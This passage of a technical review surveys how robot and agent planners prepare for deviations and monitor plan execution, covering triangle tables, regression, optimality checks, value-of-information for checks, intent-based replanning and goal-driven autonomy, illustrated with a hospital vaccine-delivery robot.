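max(t, α) + Δ.

When the planner joins leg a to leg b, the combined route has

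α = max(αₐ, α_b − Δₐ), β = min(βₐ, β_b − Δₐ), Δ = Δₐ + Δ_b.

The restaurant closes at 20:00, which is the deadline for the first leg. The second leg, over the crossing, has to begin before 15:20, and the first leg takes one minute. The deadline for the whole route is therefore 15:19, since that is earlier than 20:00.

Their algorithm, RePEAT, finds the best plan for the earliest departure time and works out how long it will remain the best. It then searches again from the moment that plan expires or another becomes better. In the example, it runs three searches, starting at 14:00, 15:19 and 15:29. The last search covers the bottom two rows of the table, because they use the same route with different waiting times.

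Thomas and colleagues prove that the stored plan grows at most in proportion to the number of periods during which places and actions are available. The best route can change only so often because leaving later either delays arrival by the same amount or, if the robot would have had to wait anyway, doesn't change it. If travel times can vary more freely, as they do with road congestion, the number of best plans can grow faster than any polynomial.

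They then tested whether replanning would be good enough. On three grid maps, they made squares randomly close and reopen, and compared the time needed to find a route with the time the route stayed valid. They also measured how often RePEAT could prepare plans for every deviation in the next 100 seconds.

| Map | Planning took longer than the plan stayed valid | RePEAT finished within 100 seconds | RePEAT finished within 30 minutes |
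|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular rooms and long hallways | 0.6% | 34.5% | 60.3% |
| Random layout | 10.8% | 36.1% | 77.8% |
| Regular rooms | 11.1% | 80.5% | 96.3% |

In the cases in the first column of figures, the route had already expired when the replanning agent finished its search, even though planning typically took milliseconds. The agent plans again from the current time, but the new route may also expire before the search ends. Replanning doesn't make the next search faster, so the agent can remain at the start indefinitely. The percentages don't measure how many agents would be stuck permanently, because a later search might happen to be faster or find a route that lasts longer.

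RePEAT had the most difficulty on the map where replanning worked best. On two of the maps, it usually took longer than 100 seconds to prepare for the next 100. But once the plan is ready, looking up a route takes less than a microsecond.

The method also assumes that the planner knows when every obstacle will move. This suits railways. Thomas and colleagues describe trains that each keep a plan for every possible delayed start, so a late train can look up a new safe route at once and send it to the others. The method could also help the hospital robot if the pharmacist was late and the lift had scheduled maintenance, but not if the lift broke down without warning.

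### Criticising a plan before acting

A language-model agent can prepare less formally by checking its plan for mistakes before it acts. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PreFlect* that reviewing a failure afterwards is too late when the agent has, for example, deleted an important file.

PreFlect checks each new plan against a list of common planning errors and revises it before the agent acts. If progress stalls, the agent makes a new plan and checks that one too. To compile the list, the researchers ran an agent three times on each of a set of tasks and selected the tasks on which it had both succeeded and failed. A language model compared the runs, and the researchers reduced its findings to three errors. The agent failed to check an answer against every condition in the question, chose unsuitable tools, or read its sources too superficially.

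Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reasoning and tool use. In tests with GPT-4.1, they also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

| Agent using GPT-4.1 | Easiest tasks solved | Hardest tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without PreFlect | 56.60% | 19.23% | 46.06% |
| PreFlect without replanning | 54.72% | 34.62% | 51.52% |
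| PreFlect without the error list | 58.49% | 23.08% | 50.30% |
| Full PreFlect | 71.70% | 38.46% | 58.18% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system raised the total from 50.30% to 59.39%. It increased the cost of the GPT-4.1 runs by 17.64%, from $46.31 to $54.48.

Checking plans in advance helped, but more than half the improvement with GPT-4.1 disappeared when the agent couldn't replan. On the easiest tasks, PreFlect without replanning did slightly worse than the original agent. Nearly all the errors PreFlect identified were missed conditions or unsuitable tools, so the results are better evidence that it catches faulty plans than that it prepares agents for changing conditions.

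One task did involve a change, because the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that had gone offline. It spent 14 steps on failed searches before deciding to look for the banner image in an internet archive. PreFlect identified that the agent's web tool couldn't retrieve images, and the revised plan, to read the archived page's source text instead, led to the answer. The check improved the second plan, but the first plan had not allowed for a missing website.

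### Deviations missing from the model

The main objection to preparation is that it covers only the deviations somebody foresaw. Cassandra needs a complete list of uncertainties and their possible outcomes. It can treat a lift that may already be broken as an unknown fact about the starting state, but it assumes nothing outside the plan changes while the agent acts. Pryor and Collins themselves doubted that building one plan to succeed in all circumstances would be productive, because the real world is too complex to predict in detail.

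One reply is that an agent can prepare for a deviation without foreseeing its cause. A policy does this for every state its model can describe. *Preparing for the Unexpected* (2018) proposes keeping a diverse set of good plans, including some that look less promising than the best one. If a change ruins the best plan, another may still work, and the agent can switch to it immediately. A hospital robot with a spare route that avoids the lift can use it whether the lift is broken, flooded or full of beds. The spare route doesn't help if it depends on the same automatic door as the original. The paper notes that when designers do expect certain changes, testing plans against them is often more efficient than keeping a diverse set.

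The other reply is to combine preparation with replanning, as both Bresina and colleagues and Wang and colleagues recommend. The planner prepares for deviations that would leave too little time to respond and replans for the others as they arise. The agent still has to notice a deviation before it can replan, and the checks in a contingency plan cover only the uncertainties its designers listed.

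## The case for monitoring the conditions a plan depends on

A plan's causal links show why each action is in the plan. According to Borrajo and Veloso, in the simplest and most common arrangement the planner passes only the list of actions, without the reasons, to the *executor*, the program that carries out the plan. The executor then cannot determine which changes in the world matter. If it also has the reasons, it can check, well before the robot reaches a step, whether the facts that step needs are still true. This is a form of *execution monitoring*, which means comparing what happens during execution with what the plan needs or predicts.

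### Triangle tables

The idea is about as old as robot planning. Around 1970, a wheeled robot called Shakey pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. A planner called STRIPS made its plans and an executor called PLANEX carried them out. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* that many problems of execution would disappear if the robot made a whole new plan after every step, but they considered this too demanding. Instead, they stored each plan in a *triangle table*, which records where every needed fact comes from. Here is the table for the vaccine plan, with a final step for unloading the box:

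| Step | From the starting state | From the corridor | From the lift | From the bridge | From unloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go along the corridor | Robot at pharmacy | | | | |
| Ride the lift | Lift working | Robot at lift | | | |
| Cross the bridge | | | Robot upstairs | | |
| Unload the box | Box on robot | | | Robot at clinic | |
| Goal | | | | | Box at clinic |

An action can supply facts only to later steps, so half the grid is always empty. Whether the robot can carry on from the lift ride depends on the facts in that row and every row below it, within the columns for the starting state and the steps already finished. These cells form a rectangle that Fikes and colleagues called a *kernel*. The facts in this kernel are that the lift is working, the robot is at the lift and the box is on the robot. If they all hold, the rest of the plan should reach the goal, because the remaining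 steps supply everything else they need.

After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the goal backwards and continues from the first one that holds. If a porter has carried the robot upstairs, the kernel for the bridge holds, and PLANEX skips the lift. If a ride fails and leaves the robot at the doors of a working lift, PLANEX tries the ride again. When no kernel holds, STRIPS has to replan. The first version of STRIPS looked for a way to make any one kernel true, so that a short detour could bring the robot back to its original plan.

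*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) gives an example of how monitoring should work, in which a robot has to push three boxes together. The robot finds that two of the boxes are already side by side, so the execution program, PLANEX, drops the step that would have joined them. The robot then drives to a door that its model wrongly records as open, finds it closed, and replans a route through two other doors.

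"Door open" was in the kernel from the start, and PLANEX checked it before every action. But PLANEX checked it against the robot's stored model of the building, which was wrong until the robot reached the door. A triangle table identifies the conditions the plan depends on, but the robot still needs a camera, a network message or a person to find out whether they hold.

### Regression

A kernel is exactly the *regression* of the goal through the remaining steps, as Fritz (2005), in *Execution Monitoring*, pointed out, although the 1972 paper does not say so. Regression works out what must be true before an action for a given set of facts to be true after it. Write ψ for the facts needed afterwards, and PRE(a), ADD(a) and DEL(a) for the facts that action a requires, makes true and makes false. Then

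R(ψ, a) = (ψ without ADD(a)) together with PRE(a), provided that DEL(a) contains nothing in ψ.

Before an action, its preconditions must hold, along with every fact needed afterwards that the action doesn't add. If the action deletes a fact that is needed afterwards, no starting state will work, so the action can't go in that position. Applying this rule backward from the last action gives the condition for each point in the plan.

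| Point in the plan | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
| After unloading | Box at clinic |
| Before unloading | Robot at clinic, box on robot |
| Before the bridge | Robot upstairs, box on robot |
| Before the lift | Robot at lift, lift working, box on robot |
| Before the corridor | Robot at pharmacy, lift working, box on robot |

In the last row, "robot at pharmacy" replaces "robot at lift", which the corridor step supplies. No action supplies "lift working", so it stays in the list back to the start. Regression therefore lets the executor check an assumption that previously went unchecked.

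Suppose the lift doors are five minutes from the pharmacy. A robot that checks the lift at minute 1 and finds it has stopped can return the vaccine to the pharmacy at minute 2. Without the check, it reaches the doors at minute 5 and gets back at minute 10. If the building's network reports the failure, the executor only has to look for "lift working" in the current list. The robot that stored the message and kept going did not make this comparison.

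The list also shows which changes the robot can ignore. "Lift working" drops off the list once the robot is upstairs, so if the lift fails after that, the plan is unaffected. FF-Replan, which compares the complete state with its prediction, would respond to the failure by making a new plan, for no benefit.

Some recent systems still check less than this. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a system that tests whether each action had its expected effects and replans if an action fails. In the vaccine plan, the robot would pass that test at the end of the corridor, because it would be at the lift doors as expected.

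Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, extended regression to facts that follow from other facts, such as "the upper floor is reachable", which might follow from either of two lifts working. Their method picks a set of basic facts that is enough to guarantee the plan, such as "the first lift is working". This keeps the list short, but if the first lift fails, the monitor may trigger replanning even though the second lift would be enough. In some of their test domains, the executor could ignore about 70% of the basic facts.

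They then changed one fact at random during simulated runs and checked whether the robot could resume the old plan at any step. They concluded that it could about half the time. The rates they list for one configuration are lower, averaging 37% across the smallest problems in the eight domains and 19% across the largest. These rates ranged from under 1% to 72%, so the amount of replanning that regression avoids depends heavily on the domain.

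### Checking whether the plan is still the best one

A plan can keep working after a better one has become available. Fritz and McIlraith, who wrote *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (2007), became interested in this problem through robot football, where the robots observe the game about ten times a second and may need to replan after each observation.

Their planner uses A*, a search method that always extends the most promising partial plan. Once a planner finds the best plan, it normally discards the partial plans that looked worse, but Fritz and McIlraith keep them. They use regression to write the cost of the plan and of each alternative as a formula over the facts that hold now. When something unexpected happens, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact. It triggers replanning if the current plan has stopped working or an alternative now looks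 better.

In one of their examples, an agent can buy goods at either of two markets. If the trip to the first costs 10 and items there cost 3 each, while the trip to the second costs 30 and items cost 2 each, then 10 items cost 40 at the first market and 50 at the second. If the order rises to 30 items, the second market becomes cheaper, at 90 compared with 100. The original plan would still deliver the goods, so a monitor that checked only whether the plan worked would miss the saving. If a price changes at a third market that appears in none of the formulas, nothing needs to be recalculated.

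They tested the method on 2,574 changes to problems of this kind, altering one fact or quantity each time.

| Result of the check | Cases |
|---|---|
| The plan was still the best | 1,785 |
| The plan no longer worked | 105 |
| An alternative looked better, and the old plan was no longer the best | 344 |
| An alternative looked better, but the old plan was still the best | 340 |

The check was on average 209 times faster than replanning, and slower in only 8 cases. In a second domain, a scheduling problem called open stacks, it was about 140 times faster. These figures overstate the total time saved, because the agent still has to replan when the check indicates it should, which happened in 789 cases, or 31%. If every replanning run took the same time, the monitor would cut total time by a little over two-thirds.

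The 340 unnecessary alarms arise because the alternatives are unfinished. An alternative may look better but never reach the goal, or turn out worse once the planner completes it, and finding out requires more planning. Fritz and McIlraith doubted that an exact test would be any faster than replanning. Borrajo and Veloso's more basic objection is that the method needs a planner that finds the best plan, which is unrealistic for many robots.

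### Plans whose steps can change order

A sequence can also fail when the same actions would succeed in another order. Suppose a robot has to put a box in an unlocked cupboard and bring a nurse the cupboard's key, in either order. If someone then locks the cupboard, the robot has to fetch the key first, but it needs no new actions. A *partially ordered plan* allows for this by recording only the orderings that matter.

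Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, treat a partial-order plan as usable if at least one of its orderings can still reach the goal from the current state. Their program works backward from the goal, computing what must be true before each action that could come last, then before each action that could precede that one, and so on. This produces a list of conditions, ordered from nearest the goal to furthest, each paired with the action to take when it holds. The program compiles the list into a diagram of yes-or-no tests on the state, so the executor can find its next action by following a single path.

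On five domains from the planning competitions, the diagram chose an action 2 to 17 times faster than a monitor that tested a sequence's conditions one by one, and about 6 times faster on average. Both methods used the same fixed sequence in that comparison, so the speedup came from the diagram, though it sometimes saved only milliseconds. Allowing other orderings let the robot continue from up to 2.5 times as many states. That count includes states that could never occur, so it is only a rough measure of how many more situations a robot could handle.

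The advantage was larger on problems that Muise and colleagues designed to need reordering. At every step, the simulation made a randomly chosen fact false. As the plans grew longer, the fixed sequence's success rate fell towards zero, while the flexible plan always reached the goal. In these problems, some ordering would always still work, which may not be true in a real building.

Flexibility also increases the number of conditions to monitor. A plan with k independent actions has 2ᵏ − 1 different conditions, which is 32,767 for 15 actions, and Muise and colleagues found the method unwieldy beyond that size. Contingency planning grows similarly when the planner prepares for every combination of events, but in Muise and colleagues' method the growth comes from the order of the robot's own actions.

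### Noticing opportunities

Some changes help the robot, and Borrajo and Veloso use the causal links in a plan to detect when someone has already done part of its work. In one of their examples, the robot has to collect an object from each of two rooms. When it reaches the first room, another agent hands it the second object. The robot no longer needs to grasp that object or prepare it for grasping, and it has no other reason to visit the second room. The program follows the links backwards and deletes all three steps without calling the planner.

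PLANEX could also skip steps, but only by jumping to a later point in the plan. Suppose the vaccine robot plans to fetch a key card, cross the bridge and use the card to open the clinic door. Before fetching the card, it learns that the door is already open. PLANEX would still send it for the card, because every later kernel that includes opening the door also includes having the card. Borrajo and Veloso's program would delete the step that opens the door and then the step that fetches the card.

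They compared this program with one that replanned whenever the state differed from its prediction. The tests covered collecting objects from rooms, asking people survey questions and cutting ingredients in a restaurant kitchen. Their program used up to 100 times less computation. On the largest survey problem, the replanning program ran out of time in two of the three versions. But the replanning program's plans were often slightly shorter, because a new search can find improvements that deleting steps cannot. In the largest room problem, with a 10% chance of help at each step, the robot took 103 actions with replanning and 110 without.

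The comparison was set up in a way that favours monitoring. In every test, the robot noticed five new objects, people or ingredients after each action, and these triggered the replanning program even when they were irrelevant to the task. A program that replanned only after a failure would have used much less computation, but it would also have missed the opportunities. Knowing which facts matter also lets a robot point its camera at them, but Borrajo and Veloso left the question of how much effort looking takes for later work.

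### When the robot is unsure what it sees

All of these methods depend on checking whether a fact is true, and robots increasingly do this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model may report that the box is on the robot in one image and missing in the next, although nobody has touched it. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026) point out in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* that a robot that replans whenever its observations differ from its expectations may then replan constantly.

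Their robot keeps a probability for each fact. It selects likely states until their total probability passes a threshold, then looks for a plan that works in all of them. They propose three triggers for replanning.

- **Improbable plan:** The states for which the robot made the plan, updated for the actions it has taken, are no longer likely enough.
- **Unsafe action:** The next action is not safe in the states the robot considers possible. This protects against a model that was confident from a distance but becomes less sure as the robot approaches.
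- **Plan exhaustion:** The robot has finished the plan, but the goal is still not likely enough to be true.

The first trigger responds to evidence that builds up over several images. The robot multiplies its current odds for a fact by the odds from the new image. If it is 90% sure that it has the box, the odds are 9 to 1. An image that suggests only a 30% chance that it does lowers its confidence to 79%, and a second such image lowers it to 62%. With a threshold of 70% and no other doubtful facts, the robot would keep its plan after the first image and replan after the second.

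In simulated household tasks, Azran and colleagues compared this system with one that accepted the model's most likely answer about each fact as true.

| Tasks | Success, accepting each answer | Success, using probabilities | Planner calls, accepting each answer | Planner calls, using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40.0% | 86.7% | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 21.4% | 57.1% | 6.4 | 1.5 |
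| Hard | 0.0% | 66.7% | 10.3 | 1.9 |

The system succeeded more often while planning less, but we can't tell from the comparison how much the triggers contributed. Planning for several states at once may account for much of the gain. For example, when a bowl might be inside a closed cabinet, the robot opened the cabinet first, and that plan works wherever the bowl is. The tests also used GPT-4.1, which is now several generations old, and the triggers would have less to correct in a model that makes fewer mistakes about images.

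### Which conditions are worth checking

Checking a condition takes time or other resources, whether it involves a phone call, a detour or a few seconds of computing. Boutilier objects that monitoring every precondition ignores this, and proposes weighing the resources each check uses against the benefit of what the robot could do with the answer. This requires estimating how likely each condition is to fail, what happens if the robot attempts a step whose condition has failed, how good the best alternative plan is at each point, and how reliable the checks are.

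For a perfectly reliable check, the value of the information is

p × (V_early − V_late),

where p is the chance that the condition has already failed, V_early is the value of the best alternative if the robot finds out now, and V_late is its value if the robot finds out by attempting the step. The difference is the loss that the check avoids. As with preparing a branch, the robot should check when the chance of failure times the loss avoided is greater than the cost.

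Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lift is out of order when the robot is ready to leave. If it is, a check would save the five-minute trip to the doors and the five minutes back, so checking is worth at most 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute. The robot should make a 20-second call to the building's control room, but should not spend two minutes going to read a status board. Halfway along the corridor, a check could save only five minutes, so it would be worth at most 30 seconds. At the doors it is worth nothing, because the robot is about to find out whether the lift works.

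Minutes are a fair measure only if each one matters equally. If ten minutes in the corridor would spoil the vaccine, a check can save it, so even a much longer check would be worthwhile.

The value of a check also depends on the checks that come later. If the robot will receive a report halfway along the corridor that takes no time to get, checking in the pharmacy saves five minutes instead of ten, and its value falls to 30 seconds. If outages usually end within a few minutes, an early warning may also make the robot turn back from a lift that would have been working by the time it arrived.

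Unreliable checks are worth less still. Suppose a status page reports 90% of broken lifts as broken, but also 20% of working ones. If 10% of lifts are broken, a report of a broken lift is correct only a third of the time, since 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.18) = 1/3. If the robot would keep going despite a one-in-three chance of failure, the report can't change its decision and has no value.

Boutilier's full model takes all of this into account, but it requires a very large calculation. A plan with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, and up to 2ⁿ combinations of checks. On a computer of the time, the exact solution for one three-step plan took 2.7 hours. Boutilier stopped the program on another three-step plan after 21 hours.

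The practical version works out when to check each condition as if it were the only one that could fail. During execution, the robot makes every check in these separate solutions and abandons the plan if any of them calls for it. Computing the solutions took about 6 seconds for the three-step plan and about 4 hours for a 400-step plan. On the one problem with a known best solution, the results were within 5% of it on average and 17% below it at worst. When every condition had at least a 90% chance of holding, all the decisions were the best possible.

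Treating conditions separately can make a plan look safer than it is. Ten independent conditions that each have a 95% chance of holding have only about a 60% chance of all holding, yet none of them seems risky enough on its own to justify abandoning the plan. Boutilier's second version corrects for this by working backward from the last condition and lowering the estimated value of continuing at each earlier one. Both versions assume that conditions fail independently, which isn't true of a lift and an automatic door on the same power supply.

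The numbers may be hard to get. A hospital probably has records of lift failures, but few people could estimate how often someone blocks a particular corridor with beds. Rough figures are still enough for the break-even rule when the time a check takes is far from the time it is expected to save. If a lift fails on one trip in a hundred, a one-second query that could save ten minutes is worthwhile, because the expected saving is 1% of ten minutes, or six seconds. The rule applies to single conditions and doesn't determine how often an agent should reconsider its whole plan.

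### Conditions missing from the model

Regression can produce only facts that appear in the goal or in some action's preconditions. If the model treats the two hospital floors as adjoining, the list will never include "lift working". Fritz traces this difficulty to what John McCarthy called the *qualification problem* in 1977. The problem is that nobody can state every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended effect. A wrong model can also trap PLANEX in the same kind of loop that FF-Replan enters at the broken lift.

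*HelpMeOut* (2026) is a benchmark for programs that watch someone do household tasks and should raise an alarm when the person makes a mistake. It includes a monitor that checks the preconditions of every action. This monitor had a full model of the actions, but it raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of the episodes that contained errors. This shows that someone can get a task wrong in many ways while every modelled condition holds. The figure doesn't measure how common such errors are in ordinary homes, because the benchmark's designers chose the errors so that seven of the nine types violate no precondition.

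A stricter comparison raises too many false alarms instead. Another monitor in *HelpMeOut* worked out a short plan for the task and raised an alarm when the person's actions made the remaining plan longer than expected. It raised an alarm in 62% of the episodes without errors, because people often do a task correctly without taking the shortest route.

Agents can also write some of the checks themselves. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), an agent lists the outcomes it expects from each step of a robot's plan and tests for them afterwards. Such checks can cover conditions that no engineer put into a model, but only if the agent includes them.

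The vaccine plan has this kind of gap because its lists of facts don't mention temperature. If a crowd in the corridor delays the robot for 20 minutes, the executor continues because the lift still works and the box is still on the robot, and it delivers the vaccine 40 minutes after it left the pharmacy. A modeller could add "box cold" to the preconditions for unloading, but would first have to know that part of the plan's purpose is to give the clinic usable vaccine.

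## The case for monitoring what the plan is for

After a delay of more than 15 minutes, the vaccine robot can still carry out every step of its plan, but the vaccine will arrive warm. A robot that monitors the purpose of the trip adds the time it has spent to the time the remaining steps will take, and compares the total with the 35-minute limit. If the crowd stops it one minute after it leaves the pharmacy, with 19 minutes of travel left, the total reaches 35 at minute 16. The robot can turn round then and have the vaccine back in the refrigerator at minute 17, while it is still cold.

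*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls an agent's mission the "why" behind its goals and distinguishes transient goals from invariant ones. A self-driving car can set aside a transient goal, such as reaching its destination, once it gets there, but it has to respect invariant goals, such as safety limits, throughout the trip. The hospital robot has a transient goal of reaching the clinic and an invariant goal of keeping the box cold. A purpose can also disappear, as when the delivery robot in *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) learns that nobody needs its package any more. Its route is clear and it is breaking no limits, but it has no reason to finish the trip.

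An agent can check whether an invariant goal holds now or whether its coming actions will violate it. *R-HTN* (2026) describes a planner with standing directives, such as staying out of a red zone. The paper distinguishes an agent that checks whether it is in the zone from one that checks whether its next few actions will take it there. For the vaccine, the first check comes too late, and the second works only if the robot looks far enough ahead to include its arrival.

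A monitor that checks only what the rest of the plan needs can detect a problem late. *Monitoring GDA Agent's Expectations Generated from Durative Effects* compares several kinds of check in 200 trials with a simulated Mars rover. The rover had to light three beacons, and at each time step there was a 2% chance of damage that made it use more fuel until it was repaired. Rovers that checked only what the remaining plan needed, a method called regression, finished every trial but burned the most fuel, because they detected the damage only when they no longer had enough fuel for the plan. Rovers that checked the effects of their past actions detected it after one action, but they didn't check preconditions, and 27% of their trials failed. Rovers that made both checks used the least fuel and had no failures.

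Rovers that checked only the next action's preconditions used about as little fuel as those that checked past effects, which is puzzling. The paper attributes this to the first group monitoring effects, but that contradicts its own definition of the check. The experiment also tested predictions about fuel rather than a stated purpose, so it supports purpose monitoring only indirectly.

### Drifting from a chosen balance

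Shaikh and Goodrich designed their 2018 system for a robot crossing an area with moving enemies. A person mixes colours on a screen to set the balance between speed, stealth and saving fuel. In *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning* (2019), they replaced fuel with safety, which they measured by distance from obstacles.

The robot stores the chosen balance as a list of weights, h, that add up to 1. It also scores each path from 0 to 1 on each aim, relative to the other available paths, and puts the scores in a second list, O. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists:

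similarity = (h₁O₁ + h₂O₂ + h₃O₃) ÷ (|h| × |O|),

where |h| and |O| are the square roots of the sums of the squared entries. A similarity of 1 means that the path's scores are in the same proportions as the person's weights. When the enemies move, the robot recalculates the scores, keeping the old costs for the part of the path behind it and using new costs for the part ahead. If the similarity falls below a threshold, it stops and shows the person a new path alongside the current one. The person decides whether to switch.

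In a simpler case, two aims, speed and stealth, have equal weight, and a path scores 0.6 on both. The similarity is 1. If an enemy approaches and the stealth score drops to 0.2, the similarity falls to 0.89, which would set off a trigger with a threshold of 0.95. But if both scores fell to 0.1, the similarity would still be 1, and the robot would continue on a much worse path. The formula measures only the balance between aims, not how well the path achieves them. It also can't express a fixed limit such as 35 minutes.

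Shaikh and Goodrich compared this trigger with two others. One prompts the person at regular intervals, and the other prompts them when the new path goes round an obstacle on a different side, which may mean a better route has opened up. The 2018 design also lets the person pause the robot at any time. That paper had no participants and reported only that in-house simulations looked promising.

In the 2019 study, 50 people recruited online looked at still images of a simulated robot, three for each trigger. They rated how satisfied they were that the robot had asked for advice and how likely they would be to recommend the new path. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 (most favourable) to 5 (least favourable), where 3 is neutral.

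| Why the robot stopped | Satisfaction with being asked | Likelihood of recommending the new path |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interval | 2.93 | 2.82 |
| Mismatch with intent | 2.07 | 1.95 |
| New path round an obstacle | 1.86 | 1.77 |

Shaikh and Goodrich report an overall average of 1.82 for the mismatch trigger, but the six ratings they list average 2.01, and their significance tests are consistent with the higher figure. With either figure, people preferred both event-based triggers to regular interruptions.

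The study is weak evidence for measuring intent, though. The obstacle trigger did at least as well without measuring mismatch. One of the three regular-interval images also got ratings of about 2, so the results may depend on which moments the researchers chose to show. The participants weren't directing a robot, and the researchers didn't measure whether the new paths led to better results.

### A ranking of priorities

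*Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020), a US Air Force dissertation, represents intent as a ranking of *quality goals* and a list of *execution constraints*. Quality goals describe how to carry out a task, such as staying in the air as long as possible or keeping a target in view, and their ranking changes during a mission. Constraints limit what the automated assistants may do. A constraint is normal when it isn't affecting the assistants, enforced when it is, and overridden when the operator has suspended it. For example, a pilot has to override the minimum safe altitude to land, but other constraints are absolute.

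Schneider points out that "operate safely" makes a poor quality goal, because software can't interpret it and nobody would trade it away. It works better split into a constraint that forbids the aircraft from passing critical limits and a quality goal that favours staying within the normal range. The aircraft can then leave the normal range when something else matters more, without passing the critical limits. In the hospital, the 35 minutes would be a constraint and a short trip would be a quality goal.

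Operators have little time to keep a ranking up to date during a mission, so Schneider proposes a program that estimates the ranking from events and passes it to the other assistants. The operator can correct the estimate.

To test the idea, Schneider had seven experienced operators of remotely piloted aircraft fly three simulated missions, pausing each mission several times so that they could rank nine quality goals. The difference between two rankings of nine goals is

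divergence = 2 × (sum of the differences in rank) ÷ 80.

Identical rankings score 0, the most different score 1, and random ones average about 0.67. Swapping only the first and last goals gives 0.4. The operators' priorities shifted during the missions, and the two most different rankings an operator gave in one mission were typically more than 0.4 apart. A ranking from the start of a mission can therefore go out of date, just as a plan can.

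The operators also disagreed with one another. At 12 of the 19 points where Schneider compared them, their rankings of the same situation differed by significantly more than 0.4, although at most points the rankings were still closer than expected by chance. Agreement improved when Schneider excluded the operators who differed most, but a working system would have to serve those operators too.

The program's estimates had a median divergence of 0.40 to 0.45 from the rankings the operators gave, which is better than guessing but far from exact. It missed the change in priorities when an operator lost contact with the aircraft, because its data didn't include the state of the link. It also missed the change after a generator failure, even though its data included the failure. The most accurate version used the operator's identity and current top goal. Adding the identity helped much more than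 adding the top goal, which suggests that priorities are partly personal. Schneider made the estimates from recorded missions, so the study doesn't show whether using them would have improved the assistants' work.

### Adding and dropping goals at sea

An underwater vehicle may spend months at sea with little chance to consult anyone. In *Online Plan Modification in Uncertain Resource-Constrained Environments* (Harris, Hawes and Dearden, 2021), scientists state their priorities before the mission by giving each possible dataset a value. The vehicle then adds or drops surveys depending on its remaining battery power and memory.

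At chosen points in the plan, the software estimates the probability of finishing. It treats the battery power each action uses as a normal distribution, adds up the means and variances for the remaining actions, and calculates

P(success) = Φ((B − μ) ÷ σ).

Here B is the battery power left, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of what the remaining plan will use, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probability is below 0.841, meaning the vehicle has less than one standard deviation in reserve, it looks for a survey to drop. Suppose μ is 90 units and σ is 10. With 100 units left, the vehicle is at the threshold. With 95 left, the probability is 0.69 and it drops a survey, even though it could easily carry out its next action.

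When it has power to spare, the vehicle evaluates adding a survey. It compares plans by multiplying the value of the data by the square of the probability of success, which favors safer plans. A plan worth 100 points with a 95% chance of success scores about 90. Adding a survey might raise the value to 120 and lower the chance to 85%, for a score of about 87, so the vehicle would leave it out. Without the squaring, it would add the survey, because 0.85 × 120 is more than 0.95 × 100.

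In simulations with scarce resources, vehicles that could change their goals completed 96.6% of missions, compared with 83.5% for a fixed plan. They gave up some data to do this, and their successful missions earned 7.7% less on average. With more resources, they earned 7.9% more than the fixed plan.

Harris and colleagues also tested a version that changed its goals when the resources used so far differed from the prediction by more than one standard deviation. This is close to a direct test of purpose monitoring, because both versions could make the same changes and differed only in what triggered them. The version that estimated its chance of finishing succeeded in 98% of missions when resources were scarce, compared with 92.5% for the other, and earned 10.5% more across all conditions. The version that used only past consumption dropped many goals even when resources were plentiful, probably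 because it reacted to higher use than expected, which matters little when there is plenty left.

These results come from simulations in which the software had the true probability distributions for battery use, which a real vehicle would have to estimate. The method also works best when the goals are independent, as separate surveys usually are.

Harris and colleagues cite a survey of expert operators of these vehicles, who named unpredictable behaviour as their largest concern about adaptive planning. A vehicle that changes its own goals could be even less predictable. Harris and colleagues therefore prepare a plan in advance for each survey the vehicle might carry out, so that operators can in theory review every change it might make.

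### Forming new goals

The underwater vehicle chooses from a list of goals that people gave it. *Goal-driven autonomy* is a design for agents that also form new ones. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes it in four steps, which the vaccine robot might carry out like this:

1. Detect a discrepancy between what the plan predicted and what happened. The robot should have reached the lift by minute 5 but is still in the corridor at minute 12.
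2. Explain the discrepancy. A fire drill has filled the corridor with people, and it will probably last another 20 minutes.
3. Form a new goal that suits the explanation, which here is to put the vaccine back in the refrigerator.
4. Rank the goals and send the most important one to the planner. The robot puts saving the vaccine ahead of reaching the clinic.

The explanation matters because the right goal can depend on what caused the delay. If the robot were late because of a faulty wheel, it might need to call a porter, since it could also fail to get back to the pharmacy.

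An early program of this kind, ARTUE, controlled a simulated navy ship. In one test, the ship was carrying cargo when a severe storm began, and ARTUE had to add the goals of finding shelter and rescuing people from a sinking vessel. Its designers had written the rules that turned explanations into goals, and had fixed each goal's priority by hand. This limitation persists. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), current AI systems still form goals in ways that are largely specific to one domain.

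Aha also acknowledges that the four-step design has no explicit way to represent constraints on goals, or to suspend or revise a goal when its plan can't go ahead. Aha's group later developed a more detailed model in which an agent can defer a goal, repair its plan or drop the goal.

### Do goals need a separate component?

In *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, McKenney and Ruml (2023) propose giving the agent the single goal of minimising cost and assigning a cost to everything it should avoid. They argue that a good enough planner will then change its behaviour when circumstances change, without any rules for forming or ranking goals.

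Their planner uses *hindsight optimisation*. It generates a set of possible worlds that fit what the agent has observed. For each action the agent could take now, the planner finds the lowest-cost way to continue in each world, then picks the action with the lowest average cost.

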